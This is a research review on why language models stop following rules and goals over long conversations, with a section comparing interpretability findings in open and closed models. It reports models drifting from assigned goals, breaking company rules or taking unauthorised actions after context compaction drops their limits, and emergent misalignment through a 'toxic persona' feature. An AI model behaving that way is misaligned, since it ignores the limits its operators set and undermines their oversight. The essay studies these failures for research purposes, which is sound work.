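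Arike and colleagues also kept the user's messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies. But a model that copied the random strings couldn't trade, which counted as maximum drift. The result shows that these models copy patterns in their own history, but not that copying caused the original drift. Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive, because most of the correlations between the two kinds of drift were not statistically significant.

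In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure to abandon it. Some of them drifted, however, when they took over from a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Both histories had the same number of steps, so length can hardly explain the difference. Copying may not explain all of it either, because the new model also inherited the wrong shares. In one version of the test, several models bought the right shares but failed to sell the ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently, so models evidently differ in how easily a bad history sways them. Post-training is one likely reason.

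Shortening the history also seems to help. *IHDec* (2026) reports that rule-breaking built up less over a conversation when the researchers replaced every earlier reply with "I understand." In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the open model Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced earlier replies with one-sentence summaries in GPT-5.2 and three open models, and the new answers were often as good or better. They also found mistakes caused by earlier replies. In one example, a model carried over a setting for one clustering method into code for a different method.

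Dilution would also predict these improvements, because all three changes shorten the context. To isolate imitation, the replacement has to be as long as the original reply. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites an earlier finding that errors in the history stop causing new errors when a model reasons before it answers. This is harder to explain by dilution because reasoning makes the context longer, although a model may also repeat its instructions to itself while it reasons.

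Imitation can't explain every failure in a long context. Du and colleagues tested five open and closed models on maths, question answering and coding. The models' performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the added text was only blank space.

### Eight rules and 12 models

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran a much-expanded version of the usual experiment, with 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers. Each trial was a scripted session about a fault in a web application. In turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number INC-08453 in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points or the word "however". From turn 6, the user told the model to continue. At one turn between 5 and 25,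 the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

The trials had three arms. The first added no text. The second added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. The third added 20 definitions with the same kind of structure but neutral content about monitoring, and was run on only two models.

In the introduction, Gamage writes that "the mechanism is attention dilution". The limitations section calls this a hypothesis because commercial APIs don't expose attention weights. But the only four models with results for each rule at each depth are open-weight: Mistral Large 3, Qwen 3.5, Nemotron 120B and Gemma 4 31B. Gamage used hosted versions, but anyone with enough hardware could download these models and measure their attention to the policy file.

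Without those measurements, the evidence for the claim has to come from the model's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of reports without bullet points, and each figure is based on 30 trials.

| Turn | Mistral, nothing added | Mistral, tools added | Qwen, nothing added | Qwen, tools added | Nemotron, nothing added | Nemotron, tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 77 | 43 |
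| 10 | 53 | 53 | 37 | 7 | 43 | 37 |
| 13 | 37 | 37 | 30 | 13 | 43 | 40 |
| 16 | 33 | 43 | 27 | 7 | 60 | 23 |
| 20 | 27 | 33 | 20 | 3 | 50 | 33 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 7 | 63 | 40 |

At turn 5, the added tools lengthened the average context from about 2,600 tokens to 12,600. If the amount of text explained the failures, the tools should have made Mistral follow the rule less often at every depth. They seem to have done so only at turn 5, by 23 points with a margin of error of about 24. Averaged over all six depths, Mistral followed the rule in 41% of reports without the tools and 39% with them.

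The tools did lower the averages for Qwen and Nemotron, by 23 and 20 points. Neither model was tested in the neutral arm, so these results can't show whether the amount of text or its content caused the drop.

### Amount or meaning

The neutral arm had two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, for which Gamage reports only the share of trials in which the model broke at least one rule. The cloud tools raised this share from 33% to 46% in Gemini and from 19% to 27% in Llama. The neutral text was almost 30% longer than the cloud definitions, but it produced a rise only 38% as large in Gemini and no rise in Llama.

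With about 180 trials per arm, Gemini's rise of 13 points has a margin of error of around 10 points, and Llama's rise of 7 points has a margin of around 9, so Llama's rise may be due to chance. The results are still evidence against the simplest form of dilution, in which any 10,000 tokens take the same share of attention from the rules.

Dilution could also depend on content. In Liu's retrieval test, competing statements took far more attention from the right sentence than neutral filler did, and definitions of cloud tools may compete with the policy file in the same way. This version of the hypothesis fits the data, but it would also have fitted the opposite result, so it predicts nothing until someone measures how much attention each text draws. Researchers could do this in Llama, whose weights are public.

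Gamage also reports a regression over 4,004 trials in which the number of tokens predicted failure and the number of turns did not. The regression doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its meaning either, because most of the variation in length within a given turn came from adding the tools.

### What fills a longer conversation

Mistral's obedience fell from 73% to 20% between turns 5 and 25, when the only new text was short prompts to continue, some tool output and the model's own replies. Adding 10,000 tokens of tool definitions lowered obedience by only about one percentage point on average. This difference would be surprising if length caused the drop.

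Simple imitation can produce the whole curve. Suppose that each reply has a 6.3% chance of introducing bullet points, and that once the model has used them, it always does so again. Starting from the observed 73% at turn 5, the share of reports without bullet points at turn *t* is

$$c(t) = 0.73 \times 0.937^{\,t-5}$$

| Turn | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted (%) | 53 | 43 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
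| Observed (%) | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |

The last value matches because the 6.3% rate was chosen to reproduce it, but the values in between are also close. The rule never loses any attention in this model, but a gradual loss of attention could produce the same curve, so the curve is not evidence for one account over the other.

Gamage argues that imitation doesn't explain why prohibitions fail more as the conversation gets longer, or why this happens in only some models. Gamage adds that if models kept following the requirements by copying, they would follow them reliably from turn 5, but Nemotron often left out a required closing tag.

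The reply is weak. Imitation does predict more failures with depth, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a first mistake. Models may also differ in how readily they copy, as Menon and colleagues found. And a model that left out the tag early could then copy that omission.

Gamage concedes that an early violation can lead to later ones, but argues that comparing the arms avoids this problem because their histories are identical. But only the user's messages were identical. The model wrote its own replies in each arm, with the extra tools already in its context, so the histories could differ.

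Gamage's released results could settle some of this, because they record whether every reply from turn 3 onwards followed each rule. In trials where no earlier reply broke the rule, late reports should mostly obey it if imitation is the cause, but should still get worse with depth if dilution is the cause. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since trials with a clean history may be easier in other ways. Gamage suggests a better experiment, in which researchers write a perfect conversation history and test models late in that conversation.

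### Habits from post-training

The paper's main conclusion is that models obey prohibitions less over time but keep obeying requirements. In Mistral, most of the decline came from two of the five prohibitions. By turn 25 with nothing added, obedience had fallen to 20% for the ban on bullet points and 53% for the ban on code blocks, but was still 87% for headers, 97% for the first person and 100% for "however". Qwen followed one of the requirements, ending each reply with a tag, in at most 47% of reports at any depth.

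Chat models typically use bullet points and code blocks to present technical material, so the pattern may have more to do with these habits than with prohibitions in general. A request for a detailed incident report also invites lists. Gamage didn't control for report length, and a longer report has more room for a violation.

Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials, so either its attention to the policy didn't fall or the drop wasn't enough to make it fail. Gamage suggests that the server might have kept the system prompt in view, but the rules were in a file that the model read in turn 2, so this wouldn't have helped. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, broke at least one rule in every trial at every depth, so it didn't need a long conversation to fail.

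The study reports only overall failure rates for the six closed models, which are the ones for which the inference from open models is needed. These rates don't show which rules a model broke. Between turns 5 and 25 with nothing added, the rate rose from 23% to 70% in Claude 3 Haiku and from 13% to 47% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In GPT-4.1 it fluctuated, from 10% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 20 and 3% at turn 25.

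### Rules that software deletes

A chatbot or coding agent may stop following a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. When a conversation gets too long, many products use compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary that may omit the rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then routine work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when the whole conversation was in its context, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of trials. The rate was 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

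Dilution instead predicts fewer violations after summarisation, because a summary leaves less text to compete with the rule. Violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. The violation rate was zero when it did and 38% when it didn't. In one test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary left it out, and in none after Chen put it back.

Chen also had three models work from one another's summaries, with 15 trials per combination. The table gives the percentage of violations.

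| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM seemed safe with its own summaries, but not with those of the other two models. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure and the acting model doesn't, but the acting model also matters. DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of trials when DeepSeek acted and 33% when Claude did. Even so, looking only at the acting model's attention would miss most of the cause.

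The effect of compaction depended on where the rule was and what kind of rule it was. The violation rate rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message and by 33 when it was in a tool's output, but it didn't rise when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software left intact. The rate rose by 50 points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 for rules such as not revealing private data, which models tend to follow without being told. Post-training can therefore hide the loss of a rule, because the model may still follow the rule after compaction removes it.

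*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with five models, four of which Chen hadn't tested. The models took unauthorised actions in 87% of trials when a summary left out the limits on what they were allowed to do, and in none when a summary kept them. The researchers removed the limits from the summaries on purpose, so the 87% doesn't measure how often real summaries cause harm.

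Chen describes Gamage's result as the same phenomenon with a different explanation, but Gamage's script never summarised the conversation, so deletion probably doesn't explain Mistral's bullet points. Dilution probably doesn't explain Chen's results, but Chen's evidence against an effect of length is thin because it comes from one model and a context of 5,900 tokens, which is short for an agent.

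### Output constraints that look like a decision

In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) noticed that an open model in a commercial system had stopped using its search tools. They tested six open models and GPT-5.4-mini on tasks that needed a search. When the models had tools but no required answer format, they all used the tools every time. When the answer also had to be in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, the six open models never used them, but GPT-5.4-mini still did every time.

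It would be natural to conclude that the format instructions had drawn attention away from the tools. In fact, the software that ran the open models had made tool calls impossible. To guarantee valid JSON, it switches off every token that would break the format. If *z<sub>a</sub>* is the model's score for token *a*, and *m<sub>a</sub>* is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the probability of the token becomes

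$$P(a) = \frac{m_a \, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b \, e^{z_b}}$$

In the Qwen models, a tool call starts with a special tag. A JSON answer can't begin with that tag, so enforcing the JSON format set the tag's probability to exactly zero, however high the model scored it. This also explains why training a Qwen model on up to 6,000 further examples didn't help. When the researchers let the model use its tools first and applied the JSON format only to the final answer, tool use went from 0% back to 100%.

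The researchers traced the cause to the software, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the problem as mainly "model-level behavior" because it appeared in two different serving programs. Their appendix lists the same component, xgrammar, as enforcing the format in both, so the two programs were not independent tests. The researchers also traced the cause only for the Qwen format in one of the programs, so it is only a likely inference for the other model families.

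Each condition had only five runs per model, but a change from 100% to 0% in six open models is unlikely to be due to chance. Anyone using these models as surrogates would have confidently predicted that GPT-5.4-mini would stop using tools too. The open models agreed because they ran on similar software. Li, Zhang and Lv suggest that OpenAI may enforce the format differently or allow tool calls in between, but they note that differences in post-training or tokenizer could also be responsible.

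### What each explanation predicts

These cases suggest several changes to a conversation for which the explanations predict different behaviour. The table assumes that the rule is to avoid bullet points and that each change leaves everything else the same.

| Explanation | More neutral text | Equally long text that draws more attention from the rule | Earlier replies that obey the rule instead of breaking it | Can the model quote the rule? |
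|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | More failures | More failures | No change, if attention to the rule stays the same | Usually |
| Imitation | No change | No change, unless the text has bullet points to copy | Far fewer failures | Yes |
| Meaning of the text | No change | More failures only if the text suggests using bullet points | No change | Yes |
| Deleted rule | A sudden rise once the software shortens the conversation | The same as for neutral text | Little change | No |
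| Habits from post-training | Failures even in short conversations | No change | Little change | Yes |
| Output constraint or hidden prompt | No change, but failures vary with the product or its settings | No change | No change | Usually |

Restating the rule near the end isn't in the table because almost every explanation predicts that it will help. A fresh copy could regain lost attention, replace a deleted rule, or give a model that was imitating its earlier replies something else to follow. Gamage says in the abstract that restating the rules restores obedience, but the study did not test this, and even a positive result would not have shown that dilution was the cause. Comparing how much restating helps in different contexts would be more informative. If dilution is the cause, it should help more in a long neutral context than in a short one, whereas if imitation is the cause, it should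 help most when the earlier replies contain bullet points, whatever the length.

### A design that separates the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to vary the following independently, instead of letting them change together as a conversation grows:

- length, for example 3,000 or 30,000 tokens;
- the meaning of the added text, which can be neutral or compete with the rule;
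- the position of the rule, before or after the added text;
- the model's earlier replies, which can follow the rule or break it but must be equally long.

Four factors with two settings each give 16 combinations. Running each combination 50 times makes 800 trials, with 400 at each setting of every factor. The margin of error on the difference between a factor's two settings is about 7 percentage points if obedience is near 50%. The margin is about 14 points when testing whether one factor changes the effect of another, so those tests need more trials. The final request should ask for an answer of fixed length, so that every answer has the same number of chances to break the rule.

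The earlier replies should come from the closed model itself, because it may treat text by another model differently. Researchers can sample many replies to the same message, sort them into those with and without bullet points, and build both histories from them. They should also use more than one kind of neutral text. On MMLU with 4,096 tokens, Liu found that ordinary neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by less than 2 points, far less than the same amount of blank space did, so using a single filler could mislead researchers about the effect of length.

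*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) measures a rule's effect on behaviour as the difference between how often a model does what the rule asks when the rule is present and how often it does so when a neutral placeholder of the same length replaces the rule. This requires only an API, so it can be used on closed models. Deleting the rule is less reliable because it also moves the rest of the text. In a small check on ten rules, deletion and replacement agreed no better than chance.

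This measure can distinguish a rule that has lost its influence from one that faces stronger opposition. Suppose that in a short conversation a model avoids bullet points in 95% of answers with the rule and 40% with the placeholder. In a long conversation, it avoids them in only 60% with the rule. The result with the placeholder then matters:

| Long conversation | With the rule | With the placeholder | Influence of the rule |
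|---|---|---|---|
| The rule has lost influence | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Pressure against the rule has grown | 60% | 5% | 55 points |

In the second row, the rule has as much influence as it did in the short conversation, including when measured in log-odds. The model breaks the rule more often because something else, such as a history full of bullet points, now has a stronger opposing effect. Lost attention to the rule fits only the first row.

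Before the experiment, researchers should rule out the simplest software causes. They can use a fixed version of the model through the API, without tools or a required output format, and keep each conversation well below the maximum length. They can also ask the model to quote the rule, using a separate copy of each conversation because quoting the rule would act as a reminder. If the model can't quote the rule, it may not have received it.

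Researchers can use the open model to derive a prediction that the rival explanations don't share. They can search for two texts of the same length, without bullet points or any mention of formatting, that draw different amounts of attention away from the rule in the open model. Suppose one text lowers the attention mass on the rule from 0.20 to 0.15 and the other lowers it to 0.05. Dilution predicts that the closed model will fail more often with the second text, whereas imitation and length predict no difference. Testing several such pairs makes the result depend less on the peculiarities of any one text.

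Before sending anything to the closed model, the researchers should record this prediction, the open model, the heads, the texts and the result that would count against dilution. Zhu's study, for example, had one preregistered main test for each experiment and labelled everything else exploratory. The prediction should be about which text causes more failures, not how many it causes, because failures begin at different levels of attention in different models. The researchers should also record the predictions from simpler measures, such as the number of words a text shares with the rule.

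## Comparing with what developers have found inside closed models

A behavioural test can favour one mechanism over its rivals but can't show it at work. A closed model's developer can look inside the model, and some developers publish what they find. When other researchers have run a similar experiment on open models, comparing the results shows directly whether an internal finding carries over. Few such pairs of experiments exist, and none of those below measures attention to a system prompt in a long conversation.

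### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell when a researcher alters their internal vectors. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about bread", recorded its internal vector just before the reply, and subtracted the average vector for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the concept vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept.

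Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one.

In May 2026, an independent researcher tried the same test on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest open Llama model, and got no successes in 400 trials. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's post-training. But Lederman and Mahowald got positive results from the same model in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026).

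| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Llama 405B, null result | Llama 405B, Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 50 | 2 | 821 |
| Depth of injection | Best at about 67% | 56% to 79% | 16% to 71%, best at 24% |
| Successes | About 20% | 0 of 400 | 4% to 32% reported an injection, 1% to 13% named the concept |
| False alarms | 0 of 100 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

The null result is much weaker than the number of trials suggests. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes that researchers who find no significant effect should state how large the effect could still be. Here that limit depends on whether one counts trials or concepts. If all 400 trials are independent, the success rate is below 0.8% with 95% confidence. But the trials covered only two concepts, and if the model either can or can't notice a given concept, two failures are compatible with its noticing up to 78% of all concepts.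 Only 160 of the trials used strengths below about 11, the level at which Llama's text began to turn into nonsense. A finer search around that level found nothing either, however. The researcher also had to compress the weights to 8 bits to fit the model on rented hardware.

The choice of layer probably mattered as well. The researcher injected concepts at layers 70 to 100 of 126, in line with the depth that worked best in Claude. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Llama reported injections most often at layer 30 and least often at layer 70. The null result may therefore come from testing Llama at the depth where the effect was strongest in Claude.

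The 13% for Llama isn't comparable with the 20% for Claude. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of the total, counted related words as correct, and didn't require the model to report the injection first.

Some of Llama's reports may also come from a general tendency to say yes. Lindsey had checked for this by asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and injection didn't produce more yeses. Lederman and Mahowald also found little bias with such questions. But when they showed each altered model a transcript and asked whether the *other* model in it had received an injection, at many layers the altered models said yes about as often as they did about themselves. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen3-235B, the second model they tested, claimed in 29% of replies to feel that it had hands. It still reported injections more often than that, so bias doesn't explain all of the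 reports at those layers.

Lederman and Mahowald also argue that noticing an injection and naming it are separate processes. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, rather than continuing it through the reply, Qwen reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, at least for injections in the later layers. The continued injection seems to push the model towards the right word. Lindsey's success rate combines the two processes, and the injection in his main experiment continued through the reply, so we can't tell from that rate how much of Claude's naming comes from the same push.

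Some features of the result do carry over. Lindsey found that base models had many false alarms and reported an injection no more often when there was one than when there wasn't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same for open models. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developer publishes a version from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. This counts against the idea that only Anthropic's post-training produces it. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised the share of injections detected from 11% to 64%, and false alarms from zero to 7%. Lindsey likewise found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse.

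In Trott's terms, the match is developmental and partly functional, but not positional. The study of open models also traced a circuit in which early features respond to the injection and switch off later features that would otherwise produce a "no". Lindsey didn't try to identify the mechanism in Claude, so this circuit can't be compared with one in Claude.

### Thinking about a word on request

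Lindsey also asked Claude models to copy out a sentence, with an instruction either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their internal vectors aligned with that word's concept vector. In every Claude model tested, the alignment was stronger when the instruction was to think about the word. Another team repeated this in 14 open-weight models from three families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, and found the effect in all of them.

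The two experiments used the same words, sentences and basic prompts, and measured the same internal quantity. But the open-model team used a stricter baseline, comparing each word's alignment with that of unrelated words instead of with zero. The team also had to correct the Gemma measurements for a few extremely large values.

The details match less well. Lindsey found a larger gap between the two instructions in the less capable Claude models, but the open models showed no clear trend with size. In the more recent Claude models, the trace of the word faded by the last layer. Among the open models, this fading was clearest in the two largest Qwen models.

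*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* ran a larger test, scoring 25 open models on several versions of the task. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, where 1 is perfect control. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models, scored highest, and in five of the seven families the newest model scored lowest. A researcher could have predicted from these models that Claude would show the effect, but not how strongly.

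The mechanism is still unknown in both open-weight and closed models. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may mark the tokens of the sentence as worth attending to, so that certain attention heads respond to them. The team that tested 14 models thinks this is plausible, since even its smallest model showed the effect, but it didn't intervene on attention to test it. One reader of the 25-model study objected that a model might only be keeping track of its instructions, which is a weaker ability than controlling its internal states.

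### Persona features and misbehaviour

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. GPT-4o, for example, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on insecure code.

OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal vectors down into many often interpretable features. They first selected the features whose activity differed most before and after the harmful training (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, 2025). They then artificially strengthened features to see which ones changed the model's behaviour. A feature they called the "toxic persona" pushed the original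 model most strongly towards misbehaviour. In the pretraining text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, tested whether reactivating features that had become less active would make the model behave well again.

The closest open-weight experiment is *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, which used a similar procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers did the work in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work. After both models were trained on data such as bad medical advice, their features for villains, gaslighting and other worrying traits became more active.

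This agreement is weak evidence of a cause, because a model that gives villainous answers will almost inevitably have more active features that people would label as villainous, whatever caused the change. OpenAI's steering experiments are better evidence, because the researchers changed a feature and the behaviour then changed.

Other open-weight studies in 2025 looked for a single direction in the internal vectors. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) discusses work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar directions in models trained on different harmful datasets. Adding the direction caused misbehaviour, and removing it made the models misbehave less. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that all these models were modified versions of one released model. The similarity therefore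 shows that different datasets can push one model the same way, but not that a different model would have the same direction.

The same limit applies to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which looked for the attention heads involved in emergent misalignment. Its three misaligned models were all versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and three of the five most important head locations were the same in all of them. Heads can share locations only because the models started from the same weights, so outsiders can't use these locations to tell which heads to look for in GPT-4o.

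The training method can matter even within one model. Drake and Eberstadt found a causal persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B, and moving it into a model that shared only the pretraining made 2.8% of that model's answers misaligned. Harmful training used this direction when it changed only small add-on matrices (a common shortcut called LoRA), but not when it changed all the weights. A comparison with GPT-4o could therefore fail just because the researchers trained the open model differently.

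The findings from open and closed models so far match in their broad pattern. In both, features for bad characters become more active after narrow harmful training, and researchers can turn the misbehaviour up or down. Nobody seems to have checked whether the toxic persona feature and its open counterparts respond to the same text. OpenAI examined its feature on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If it published the feature's activity on each conversation, outsiders could run an open model on the same conversations and calculate how closely the two features' activity correlates.

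### Attention heads in Claude

Anthropic has also published work on attention in one of its closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain why a head attends to a particular token. They write the internal vectors at both tokens as sums of features. Before scaling and softmax, the attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

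$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, b_j \; f_i^{\top} W_q^{\top} W_k \, f_j + \text{remainder}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *f<sub>i</sub>* at the token the model is processing, and *b<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of feature *f<sub>j</sub>* at the token the head may attend to. *W<sub>q</sub>* and *W<sub>k</sub>* are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys.

In one example, Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they did not. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads, attention shifted between the two groups and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is causal evidence from a closed model that attention can decide an answer. Kamath and colleagues say it fits earlier work that found heads for checking consistency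 in open models, though the methods differed.

To stop Haiku from completing a repeated name, the researchers had to alter 3% to 10% of its attention heads. They needed to alter fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, an experiment that switches off a few heads could understate their importance.

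*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what an attention head does across many texts. One head in Haiku seemed to measure the width of lines, but it also connected the parts of split words and the digits of years. Another attended to the item that didn't belong. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities in a country and one foreign city, this head attended most strongly from the country's name to the foreign city.

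One case from a closed model shows directly why attention weights can mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this second head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", where an earlier head had placed information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Summing attention over mentions of Zambia would have missed this connection.

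Neither study tests dilution. Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores before softmax, which can stay the same when dilution lowers a rule's attention weight. They acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain the competition between tokens. Luger and colleagues say that such competition would be "invisible to us", and they leave long contexts and the role of the system prompt to future work.

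HeadVis gives outsiders a small view of a closed model's attention. Anthropic has put some of Haiku's heads online, along with all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, an open model. The Haiku heads come with texts that Anthropic has already processed, and the public release of the tool doesn't let users enter new ones. The paper doesn't match Haiku's heads with Gemma's. Outsiders could start matching them by giving Gemma similar sentences about cities and searching for a head that picks out the foreign city.

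### Closed models for behaviour, open models for internals

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) has the same split design as the 2024 study of instruction drift. In 145 runs, Dadfar had Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking observe their own processing up to 1,000 times in a single reply. All three used words such as "loop" and "shimmer". Dadfar then looked for internal counterparts of such words in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

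In 50 runs of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the more often the model used "loop" and related words, the more similar the size of its internal vectors was from one token to the next (r = 0.44). In 25 texts about things like roller coasters, the correlation was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the link is specific to self-examination. But with so few runs, the difference between the two correlations isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.10). The word "pull", which was the prompt's term for an observation, had a correlation of 0.40.

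In Qwen, the strongest correlation was between "mirror" words and a different internal measure. It was 0.62, against −0.09 in ordinary texts, a much clearer contrast than in the other open model. Because the two open models differ in which words correspond to which measures, we can't use either to infer what "loop" corresponds to in Claude, if anything. Dadfar says that confirming that the same mechanisms operate in the closed models would require access to their activations, through published weights or an API.

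### What more access would allow

Michaelov and colleagues judge that a closed model is not sufficient for research into mechanisms, and that even open weights are sufficient only sometimes, because some questions also require the training data or code. But developers could provide several kinds of access short of publishing the weights:

| Access to the closed model | What outsiders could check | What would stay open |
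|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether failures follow the predicted pattern | Which internal process produces them |
| Log-probabilities | Small changes in the odds of an answer, and how well a surrogate predicts them | The same |
| Activations | Whether a trace of the rule survives late in a conversation | Whether attention carried it there, and whether the model uses it |
| Attention weights | Whether attention to the rule falls, and whether the fall predicts failure | Whether the fall causes failure |
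| Changes to internals | Whether restoring attention restores obedience | Whether the finished product fails for the same reason |

If outsiders had activations from current Claude models, they could repeat the test of thinking about a word. They still couldn't calculate attention, because that also requires the query and key matrices. The developer would have to return the attention weights, or just the attention mass on a span of text that the outsider marks. Separate figures for each head would reveal how many heads the model has, so a developer that wants to keep this secret might return only an average across heads.

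The last row of the table reflects what Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem, which is that outsiders can't separate the model's behaviour from that of the software around it. They suggest that developers could offer the model without that software and keep versions available that don't change. To support claims about a product, outsiders would need to test both the model alone and the full system.

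Developers could also run an outsider's test themselves and return only the result. Lederman and Mahowald's work suggests a test in which the injection ends before Claude replies. If continued injection is what makes a model name the right concept, Claude should then name the concept correctly less often but report an injection about as often as before. Anthropic, unlike outsiders, already has the means to run this test.

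Outsiders would have to trust the developer's code and its choice of what to report. The developer can let outsiders check the code by first running it on an open model, where they can repeat the measurement. To prevent selective reporting, both sides can agree in advance on the analysis and on publishing any result. The developer should also name the exact model version it tested and say whether customers use the same one.

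For attention dilution, an outsider could send the developer ten pairs of texts like those in the behavioural test, with a prediction of which text in each pair takes more attention from the rule. The developer would measure the attention in its own model and report how many predictions were right. Guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. The developer could then restore attention to the rule in conversations where the model had disobeyed it, run the matched controls, and report how often the model obeyed.
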